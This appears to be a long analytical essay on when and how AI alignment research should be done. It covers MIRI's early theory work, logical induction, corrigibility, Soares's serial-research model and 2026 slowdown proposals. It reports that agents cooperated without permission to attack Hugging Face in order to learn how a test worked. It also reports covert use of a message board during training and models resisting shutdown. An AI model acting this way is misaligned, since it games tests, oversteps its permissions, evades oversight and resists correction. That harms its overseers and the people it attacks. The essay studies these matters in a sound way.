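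Hanson could believe that AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people. He argued that they would start out working for particular humans in a human society. Kokotajlo replied by imagining an Atlantis that hires European workers and uses European technology, but whose laws forbid Atlanteans to understand that technology. After 300 years, Europeans outnumber Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run the economy. He thought the Atlanteans would be foolish to feel safe just because the change had been gradual and the Europeans had begun as their servants.

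*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents together attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, and they attacked mainly to learn how a test they were taking worked. This is some evidence against Hanson's view of coalitions, because the agents cooperated without permission. But they wanted to pass a test rather than take power, and they all came from one company.

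The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other, smaller incidents across all the major AI companies. So far, this matches Hanson's prediction that problems would appear often and on a small scale before they became disastrous. But the incidents also fit Byrnes's story of accidents that keep getting worse, so their number does not show which of them is right.

But developers can learn from small failures only if somebody notices them, and the warnings were less visible than Hanson's examples, such as car crashes. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the break-in.

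It is also doubtful that the warnings came early enough. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months, powerful misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, even with help from AI. On either estimate, the warnings came too late for the work to be finished at the current speed of AI development.

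A slowdown would make L longer, but people have to agree on one first. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, as Alberto recounts, while President Trump rejected it and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that in November Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model. Amodei revealed the delay in an essay. Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought it did not go far enough.

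Hanson can fairly claim that serious warnings came before any catastrophe and that they changed the minds of powerful people. He was also right that researchers would learn much more from real systems. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and nobody could have studied them in 2019. There is little sign so far that earlier false alarms caused the political resistance. Trump's stated reason for resisting was that whoever wins at AI wins, a slogan that would have been just as attractive without those alarms.

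His critics can say that the gold mine opened very late. They can also point out that people from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the break-in. Both organisations belong to the field that Hanson thought it was too early to build in 2019. If everyone had taken his advice, OpenAI would have had few experienced outsiders to call. Whether he was right about the research itself depends more on whether the fixes that companies develop for today's agents keep working on stronger ones. If they do, most of the work could wait for real systems. If each new generation gets around them, researchers will need the theory that they did not have time to develop.

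## MIRI's early research programme, 2013 to 2024

The work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the closest thing to a trial of starting early. From 2013 its staff worked full-time on the theory of safe AI, when hardly anyone else did and nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. Hanson advised against this kind of early work.

MIRI was founded in 2000, but its foundational safety research began later. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was a mistake, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people worried about existential risk,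 much as Ord later recommended. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and decide, was its main focus for only about four years after that.

### The case for theory first

In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI used the study of causation as a model for AI safety research. Philosophers spent centuries asking how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does so in seconds. Muehlhauser thought every part of the alignment problem was at some stage of the same progression.

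Muehlhauser worried most about the step from philosophy to mathematics, because people can leave something out without noticing. Some sophisticated thinkers had said that Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that favours simple explanations, solved the whole problem of learning from experience. He replied that it did not, for fairly subtle reasons. His main example, causation, is also discouraging because it took centuries, whereas AI safety was, in a phrase he borrowed from Nick Bostrom, "philosophy with a deadline".

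In December 2014, MIRI published *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a list of research problems. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that mattered for safe AI in particular. They also wanted problems that people could not safely leave to machines. For example, if an AI has a reason to deceive its programmers, nobody should rely on it to work out how to remove that reason.

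Soares and Fallenstein argued for theory by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of such a search it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for intelligence in general. They accepted that nobody could explain why a particular system works before it exists, but thought researchers could already define the problem it was supposed to solve.

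MIRI's researchers expected such definitions to help whether advanced AI came in ten years or a hundred. They admitted that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but thought that making no preparations was a larger risk. Soares later also argued that theoretical work cannot be put off because it is mostly serial.

### Logical induction

One problem on the list was how to reason with uncertainty about mathematics. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a 10% chance that it is a 7, but ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If the claim is true, it follows from basic arithmetic, and the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of whatever implies it. The reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In effect, the theory describes only a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence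 of what they know. No real machine can do this, and an AI faces the same kind of uncertainty whenever it predicts what a complicated program will do.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders respond. A trader is a program that computes its strategy for day n reasonably quickly (in time polynomial in n). A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting every outcome that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices.

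Suppose a reasoner prices shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for every n, and each share pays $1 if the statement is true. About a tenth of the shares pay out, so a trader who keeps buying gains about 5 cents a share on average. If the price is 20 cents, a trader can gain about 10 cents a share by selling. Unless there is a quick way to predict the digits, the reasoner can stop both traders only by moving its prices towards 10 cents. Other traders enforce consistency without understanding the statements. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and collect $1 whichever is true.

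The main theorem is that a computer program can produce unexploitable prices for any theorem prover. The proof constructs one in three steps:

1. Combine all the traders into one firm, giving each a limited budget and a fixed weight, so that if any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.
2. On day n, look at the firm's strategy and search for prices at which it can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.
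3. Add up the gains. A half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never total more than $1, so the firm cannot exploit the market, and neither can any trader.

Suitable prices always exist in the second step because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. This rule also handles paradoxical statements, such as "this statement's price today is below 50 cents." If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the statement would have no stable price. With smooth trading, its price settles very close to 50 cents.

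Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that a good reasoner of this kind should have. They designed logical inductors around only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow. For instance, the price of every statement eventually settles, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. The final price is never $0 or $1 for a statement that the theorem prover can neither prove nor refute. The reasoner also learns patterns among statements, often long before the theorem prover produces the proofs.

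The result is a long way from a usable system. The algorithm is extremely slow, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate in advance how long the price of a provable statement will take to come close to $1, because such a program could be used to decide whether any given statement has a proof, which is known to be impossible. No one can direct a logical inductor to concentrate on the question that matters for a decision. It may also give poor answers about what would follow if a false statement were true, and an agent needs such answers when it considers actions that it will not take. The theorem does not concern goals, so an AI could reason in this way and still be dangerous.

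Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm impractical. They hoped it would inspire useful methods, as they thought Solomonoff induction had, even though no computer can run Solomonoff induction. The algorithm has influenced other theorists. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about logic. But there is little sign that it has made any AI system safer.

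### What outside reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, tried to assess this research in 2016. It asked MIRI for five especially good papers or results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, to learn what an extra recruit might contribute. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and two of the four reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

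Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The clearest exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on systems that reason about computations like their own. Its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. The reviewed output as a whole seemed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and the advisers thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, but dividing that by the reviewed output would be unfair because the sample favoured new staff and left out much of its work.

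The advisers also doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). That judgment now looks like the most damaging part of the review, because deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems and the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers long before 2036.

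The review was weakest on logical induction, which was MIRI's best result and one of the five items. MIRI had not written it up and asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, the reviewers' reaction is weak evidence against the research, but a funder also could not use expert reviews to find out whether the research was failing. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, still called the reviews a very valuable record of experts' responses.

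Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant because it was unsure of its own judgement, hoped to increase the number of technical people interested in AI risk, and credited MIRI with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. These reasons had little to do with the papers. Ord made exceptions for early research for similar reasons.

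In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It had received a very positive review of logical induction from an outstanding machine learning researcher. It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. One reviewer's opinion made a large difference, which suggests that few people were able to judge the work.

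### MIRI's own verdicts

By then MIRI was moving away from its first agenda. MIRI (2016) announced in May that half its team would study advanced systems inspired by neural networks. In 2017 it began a new programme that involved much more engineering, and it kept most of the research private. Soares later said he was most excited about research to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the methods behind modern machine learning. By the end of 2019, after two years of hiring, the research team was about to reach 20 people.

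A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. He also said they had been moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive.

This verdict concerned the 2017 programme. Work on agent foundations continued, and MIRI called two new mathematical frameworks its most interesting public work of the year. One, Cartesian frames, describes agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

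MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, about four and a half times as much as in 2015, so a shortage of money is not a good explanation for the failure. But the failure does not show that money cannot speed up theoretical work, because much of the increase went to a different, largely secret programme.

In its 2024 update, MIRI made policy and communication a higher priority than research. Its new goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon wrote that technical progress at MIRI and elsewhere had been small compared with what was needed. GPT-4 had also impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was nine years to human-level AI. Politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. One colleague disagreed in a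 footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI could do best, especially if it supported safety standards. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

### Slow, wrong or too late

People often confuse three explanations for this record: progress was slow, the approach was wrong, or time ran out. Suppose a programme has to solve 20 problems in order and each takes two years, so it needs 40 years. If AI arrives after 20 years, the programme was too slow, but it also ran out of time. It would have finished if it had worked twice as fast or started 20 years earlier. If the 20 problems were the wrong ones, neither change would have helped.

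MIRI's own statements mostly support the view that progress was slow for the time available, but speed varied a great deal between problems. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein asked how a limited reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, a subject logicians had studied since at least 1955. Garrabrant and colleagues had a good partial answer within two years. Progress was much slower on problems that nobody had managed to state precisely, such as what makes an agent willing to accept correction.

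The evidence that the approach was wrong is less direct. Deep learning succeeded without the theory MIRI wanted, and developers have found little use for that theory since. The 2017 programme was even riskier, because it could have helped only if somebody built advanced AI on different foundations. But many at MIRI had some hope for the underlying theory in 2020. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, so their turn to policy was not an endorsement of empirical research.

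If the research was only short of time, a slowdown could still rescue it. Bourgon seemed to allow for this when he wrote that he was more pessimistic about technical work succeeding in time if policy did not give it more time. Yudkowsky and Soares thought a few extra years would not be enough. In their view, people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability and should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent.

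It is impossible to tell from a single small programme which explanation is right, because no second team worked on the same agenda with five times the staff, or with the same staff inside a university. MIRI also changed its subject, size and level of secrecy within a few years, so even its own early and late periods are hard to compare. The advisers' remark about supervision suggests another possible cause, the researchers' inexperience and isolation from other academics. If that was the cause, the lesson would be about how to organise theoretical research rather than when to begin it.

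MIRI's record shows that a small group can prove substantial theorems about reasoning before anyone knows how advanced AI will work, something Hanson's argument makes sound nearly impossible. But such work can continue for years without making real systems noticeably safer, so starting early is not enough by itself.

### Problems that theorists named early

Defenders of mathematical safety work judge it partly by the questions it raised. David Manheim and others argue that many machine learning researchers now study problems that theorists identified years earlier. Manheim also points out that AI may take longer to develop than expected, and that methods good enough for human-level systems may fail on far more capable ones. He adds that some people suited to this mathematics are less suited to machine learning, so funding the mathematics need not take researchers away from more urgent work.

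Published papers let us check the claim about origins for one case, the shutdown problem. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein asked how to give an agent preferences that would make it shut down when someone pressed a button, without also giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. They called the broader quality of accepting correction "corrigibility". The paper on corrigibility, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, came first among the six supporting papers in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), and a workshop published it in 2015. The off-switch game addressed a closely related question a year later.

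*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) credits Soares and colleagues with the original framing. It describes a version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that is almost the same as the one from 2014, but drops the requirement that agents avoid causing their own shutdown, since people might want an agent to encourage its shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

Experimenters know this literature too. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), a paper on testing how AI agents respond to shutdown, cites the 2015 paper. It also cites an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some leading language models resist shutdown when they have unfinished tasks.

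Citations connect MIRI's theory to current experiments, though they do not prove that the experimenters needed the theory. Soares and Fallenstein took the basic worry partly from Stephen Omohundro, who had argued in 2008 that most agents have reasons to protect their goals. Anyone who ran enough AI agents would probably have seen one avoid shutdown eventually. MIRI added a precise statement of the behaviour people should want, about a decade before there were capable agents to test. That statement included an easily overlooked condition, that the agent should not manipulate people into leaving the shutdown button alone.

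MIRI did not find a way to produce this behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein's best technique, which is meant to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, was by their own account only a partial solution. Still, the early definition was cheap, as MIRI's entire budget in the year the corrigibility paper appeared was less than a quarter of what it spent in 2020.

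## Nate Soares's model of serial and parallel research

MIRI's researchers put theory first partly because they thought it was the part of alignment that nobody could speed up later by hiring. This reason did not depend on their results. Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in 2013, and Nate Soares put numbers on it in 2022.

### The 2013 debate about economic growth

Yudkowsky asked in 2013 whether slower economic growth would be good news. He thought growth was very good in general, but he saw the future as a race between safe and unsafe AI. He argued that safe AI would need more mathematics and more insights that build on one another, while people could assemble unsafe AI from many separate pieces. Unsafe AI would also benefit more from raw computing power. A richer world would pay for more work on both at once, which would help unsafe AI more and bring the deadline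 for safe AI closer. He preferred worlds where that deadline was 2055 to worlds where it was 2035. He did not suggest slowing the economy on purpose, because such efforts would have tiny effects and many would be risky. He was asking whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to speed it up.

Katja Grace, who later co-founded AI Impacts, replied that economic growth should have the opposite effect on serial work. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people, each of whom would have had to learn the subject first. Inventions such as self-driving cars and better coffee lids, for example, give researchers more time to think.

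Suppose a line of theory takes one person 25 years at eight hours a day. If growth lets the theorist work a ninth hour each day, it takes about 22. If growth also brings AI forward from year 26 to year 24, the theorist still finishes in time. Growth does harm only if it shortens the time until AI by more than it shortens the research. Yudkowsky's point about computing power is a reason to expect that it would, but does not prove it.

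Paul Christiano thought the effect was negligible. He listed five things that had to be true for it to dominate, including that AI would come quite soon and that serial depth was the main obstacle to making it safe. He gave each a probability of at most a half, and all five together less than 1%. He estimated that a 1% rise in productivity would make the future about 0.00002% worse, and that the benefit from a lower risk of war would be several orders of magnitude larger.

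Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. He thought one of the five steps was irrelevant and merged two others. He gave the remaining three odds of at least 5 to 1, 2 to 1 and 10 to 1, which together imply a probability of about 50%. He also argued that the size of the effect did not matter if he was asking only whether growth was good or bad. That answer is fair only if growth has no larger effects on the long-term future, and Christiano thought it had several.

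In an essay from the same period, Christiano argued that faster overall progress is roughly neutral for the distant future. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the following century much more pleasant, but the same later events would have happened 100 years sooner. Faster technology helps people deal with problems, but it also brings the next man-made problems closer at almost the same rate. He thought the balance between different kinds of progress was about ten times as important as the overall speed.

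He was less sure about AI itself. According to Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), he believed faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, but that AI might also help with other existential risks, and he was highly uncertain about the net effect. By November 2026 he was predicting that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, as Zvi reports, and calling for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. This is consistent with his earlier essay, because someone can be neutral about the speed of progress in general and still want to slow down one technology that has got ahead of its safeguards.

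### 1,000 person-years

Soares was arguing against researchers who admit that their work speeds up AI but defend it because it speeds up alignment more. He asked readers to suppose that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought 1,800 people over ten years was more realistic, because perhaps a tenth would do the job correctly, and only half the time. The other 100 form four blocks of 25 years each, which extra people cannot shorten. The blocks can run at the same time, so the project takes at least 25 years.

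If AI is 26 years away, a project that starts today finishes with a year to spare. Now suppose that some researchers complete all 900 person-years of parallel work but bring AI two years closer by doing so. When AI arrives in year 24, each of the four serial blocks still needs another year of work. In this model, the project fails completely even though 996 of the 1,000 person-years are done.

The result depends on the length of the blocks. If the same 100 person-years came in twenty independent blocks of five years, 200 people could do all the research in five years. They could start as late as year 19 and still be ready by year 24. Giving up two years to have 900 person-years of research finished would then be well worth it.

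| Longest serial block | AI arrives in year 26 | AI arrives in year 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 21 years to spare | 19 years to spare |
| 25 years | 1 year to spare | 1 year too late |
| 30 years | 4 years too late | 6 years too late |

Losing two years changes the outcome only if the longest block takes between 24 and 26 years. Soares picked a number in that narrow range, which makes the example vivid but makes two years look far more important than they usually would be. He called the example a toy model and said his real picture was more complicated.

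A better version of the argument allows for uncertainty about the longest block of serial work. Suppose this block is equally likely to take any length of time up to 50 years, and that the parallel work will get done anyway. Each year before the deadline then adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success. Research that brings AI two years closer lowers that chance by 4 points, so it is worth doing only if it also shortens the serial work by at least two years, which no amount of parallel work does. Soares was therefore right that "two units of alignment for one of capabilities" is a poor way to judge research, even though losing two years would rarely cause failure by itself.

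Soares was more pessimistic than the example suggests. He thought 25 years was fast for the kind of conceptual progress he had in mind, and his median forecast for AI was sooner than "decades". If he was right, people would probably run out of time with or without the extra two years. He was thinking mainly about scenarios in which humanity succeeds, which he expected to have more time.

### Two limits on hiring

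Soares's example also assumes that the parallel work does not have to wait for the serial work. If it does, the formula from the first section applies, and N researchers finish in T = S + P/N years. With 25 years of serial work (S) and 900 person-years of parallel work (P), 900 people finish in year 26 and 180 people finish in year 30. If the parallel work also comes in pieces that each take five years, the project cannot finish before year 30 however many people work on it, so it fails even with the later deadline.

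This formula gives every new researcher the same value as the last. To include the parallelisation penalty, economists replace N with N^λ, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1:

T = S + P/N^λ

If λ is 1, there is no penalty, and if it is 0, extra people add nothing. At λ = 0.5, ten times as many people make about 3.2 times as much progress, because the square root of 10 is about 3.2. The following table uses 10 years of serial work followed by parallel work that would take one person 100 years.

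| Researchers | Finishing time if λ = 1 | Finishing time if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 years | 42 years |
| 100 | 11 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 10.1 years | 13.2 years |
| 10,000 | 10.01 years | 11 years |

A low λ makes it expensive to shorten the parallel stage. At a λ of 0.5, a funder needs four times as many people to halve that stage. Serial work sets a minimum time, here ten years, that no budget can reduce. The two limits can look the same from outside, because in both cases a funder hires many people and sees little change. But a funder limited by a low λ can still pay for more speed, while one limited by serial work should spend the money on something else, such as an earlier start.

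The evidence about λ is poor even outside AI. λ can rarely be inferred from a field's history, because problems tend to get harder as the number of researchers grows. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is consistent with a λ of about 0 if the task was no harder than before, since the extra people then added nothing, but also with 0.5 if it was about four times harder, or 1 if it was 18 times harder.

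Estimates of λ for AI are mostly guesses. One critic of Soares's view estimated that if a fifth of AI researchers left the field, AI progress would slow by 5–10%, assuming that about half of progress comes from computing power. Those figures imply a λ between roughly 0.5 and 1 for research on AI capabilities. Alignment research is harder to measure, because people do not agree on what would count as twice as much progress.

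### Which work is serial

Soares considers what he calls "AI psychologizing" the clearest example of parallel alignment work. If people had an AI with a fairly comprehensible mind and good tools for looking inside it, a large number of researchers could study different parts of it at the same time. He doubted that people would get that far in practice. Observing how current systems behave is also mostly parallel, since researchers can make their observations without waiting for each other's.

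Soares considered work most serial when it requires a theoretical understanding of minds and optimisation, or the right concepts for thinking about them. Much current research falls between the serial and parallel ends. One participant in the discussion suggested that interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, also has serial steps. People first had to find out how to interpret the main type of language model at all, and each method builds on earlier ones.

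Soares gave two kinds of historical example. In the first, a lone thinker withdraws for a handful of years and rebuilds a subject's concepts, as he thought Albert Einstein did for general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck for algebraic geometry. In the second, which is slower, a field grows up around slightly wrong ideas that are good enough to train a new generation, whose members know the subject well and are young enough to see it differently. Soares saw this pattern in mathematical analysis, metamathematics (the mathematical study of mathematics) and quantum physics. He argued that if alignment needs three such rounds, nobody will fit them into five years, however many people join.

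These examples support very different block lengths. Einstein took about eight years to get from the first idea of general relativity to the final equations, which is closer to the harmless five-year block than to the fatal 25-year one. Quantum physics fits the longer block well. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg published the first full theory in 1925, at the age of 23. But Erwin Schrödinger found an equivalent theory within a year, at 38, so new people may have been less important than the new experimental results that had been accumulating for 25 years.

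This disagreement about generations also affects the debate about growth. Christiano counted ageing and death as losses because people take their knowledge with them, and he thought growth helped by fitting more work into each career. If Soares is right that new concepts often need new people, that extra work does little to speed up the slowest step, and Grace's reply to Yudkowsky is weaker than it appears.

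### Objections to the model

All of these examples come from mathematics or theoretical physics, and a commenter on Soares's essay argued that such work is almost uniquely serial among human activities. Engineering divides much better, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem and lacks the framework engineers would need, because researchers don't know even in principle what solving it would involve.

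The wartime comparison fits this reply fairly well. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the Manhattan Project began hiring tens of thousands of people only after others had worked out the basic idea of a bomb. The war showed how far money can shrink P/N, but it provides little evidence about S. The same is true of the very long proofs that teams of AI agents have recently checked, since people had already found the proofs. The reply is still open to criticism, because its force depends on how much of alignment lacks a framework, and that can change as people learn more about real systems.

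Another objection is that the case for favouring serial work depends on somebody knowing which work is serial and assigning the right people to it. Nobody knows this, and researchers may have to do parallel work to find out. Suppose there are twenty possible frameworks, only one is right, and each takes five years to test. A single team testing them one after another needs about 52 years on average, while twenty teams testing one each need five. The problem looks like a long serial chain to the single team, but most of that time goes to a search that other teams could have shared. Adding teams doesn't help if researchers can think of each framework only after the previous one has failed, which is roughly what Soares believed about the history of science.

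Someone in the 2013 debate also pointed out that institutions such as peer review already help people divide work that is naturally serial, and that mathematicians have explored some new areas quickly as a result. This is a reason to expect a larger field to make some progress on theory, though not in proportion to its size.

Building advanced AI may also have serial steps. If it does, research that speeds up only the parallel part brings AI no closer, and the researchers Soares was criticising have done no harm. For example, if capabilities research contains a 26-year serial chain, AI will still take 26 years even if twice as many people improve the software around that chain. Soares's argument therefore requires either that AI needs few new insights or that alignment-minded researchers are working on the insights it needs. Progress since 2022 gives some support to the first condition, since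 companies have got very far by enlarging and refining the methods they already had.

The critic who estimated the effect of losing a fifth of AI researchers rejected the distinction altogether, comparing alignment to the safety of nuclear fusion, which people cannot study separately from how to make fusion work. The critic argued that a theorist studying how an ideal agent learns has to build agents and see what happens, or mistakes will go uncorrected. The critic also worried that if everyone concerned about safety left capabilities research, the remaining researchers would have learned to ignore warnings just when they most needed to hear them.

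The critic's claim is too strong as a general rule, because results such as logical induction show that some theory can advance without experiments. But the objection is serious for the longest chains of research, since a theorist who works for 25 years without checking against reality may make a mistake in year two. In that case, serial time is valuable only if researchers have some way to discover the mistake and correct it.

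Soares's exception to his own rule partly answers this. He was more positive about niche theoretical research, even when it might speed up AI, because it addresses what he saw as the bottleneck. Still, he guessed that it would fail and did not want everybody to do it. He also warned that if unusual research does shorten timelines, it is more likely to shorten them by a lot, so he advised theorists to be as careful about publishing as anyone else.

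People also might not need a complete theory. A practical craft of alignment might be good enough for AI at about the human level, and that AI could then help people prepare for the next level. One commenter called this "alignment escape velocity", since the craft would have to stay ahead of AI's abilities at every stage. The longest chain of serial work would be only the work needed for the next generation of systems. Whether the craft could stay ahead depends largely on how quickly new generations arrive.

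### Slowing AI to gain serial time

Soares's model gives a reason to prefer a slowdown to a larger budget, because only a slowdown gives every serial chain more time. Soares did not expect much time to be available once AI was close to dangerous. He imagined a researcher who promises to build AI almost to the point of danger and then stop to study it. He replied that by then several groups would be close to the same discovery, many of the key ideas would be public, thieves could probably steal the rest, and some excited people would carry on regardless.

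Others put the highest value on that late period. One commenter thought that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of advanced AI and reaching superintelligence could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. On this estimate, extending the period from one year to two is worth as much as extending it from ten to twenty. The commenter also saw a case for keeping AI systems close to the limit of what is technically possible, so that there would be fewer sudden jumps later. Someone replied that the period might have a negative length, since people could build a superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of.

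In 2022, Soares said Anthropic seemed to be doing the best job of not advancing the public frontier of AI, although he thought its staff weighed the risks differently from him. Anthropic has since become one of the leaders of that frontier, and it is now trying a small slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic plans to use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

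Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low.

A six-week delay to pretraining at Anthropic gives some safety researchers more extra time than others. A security team that has to protect one particular model gains the full six weeks. A theorist whose work must be ready before anyone builds dangerous AI gains only a few days, because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. The company therefore loses little of the progress that leads to dangerous AI. In Soares's model, the delay mostly affects work outside the longest chain of serial steps.

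Even the six-week pause in pretraining is hard for outsiders to check. A commenter quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower.

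Amodei's other proposal would gain more time. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence using the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures are not an independent check on Lifland's.

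| Measure | What it postpones | Median or modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
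| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period slows AI development more than a single delay would, because it applies again to each model that helps build the next. But the effect is limited because companies can continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

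These delays are all short compared with Soares's blocks. If the longest block is equally likely to have any length up to 50 years, as in the earlier example, a delay of 126 days would raise the chance of success by about 0.7 percentage points, and a delay of two and a half days by about 0.01. In his first essay on the subject, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide it.

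These comparisons may undervalue the waiting period. The rule Amodei describes would stop companies from using a new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, but not from using it for alignment research. Safety researchers would then have the better model to themselves for two or three months in each generation. If the model could do some of the serial thinking faster than people can, a month near the end might contain more steps than a month now, by the same reasoning Grace applied to coffee lids.

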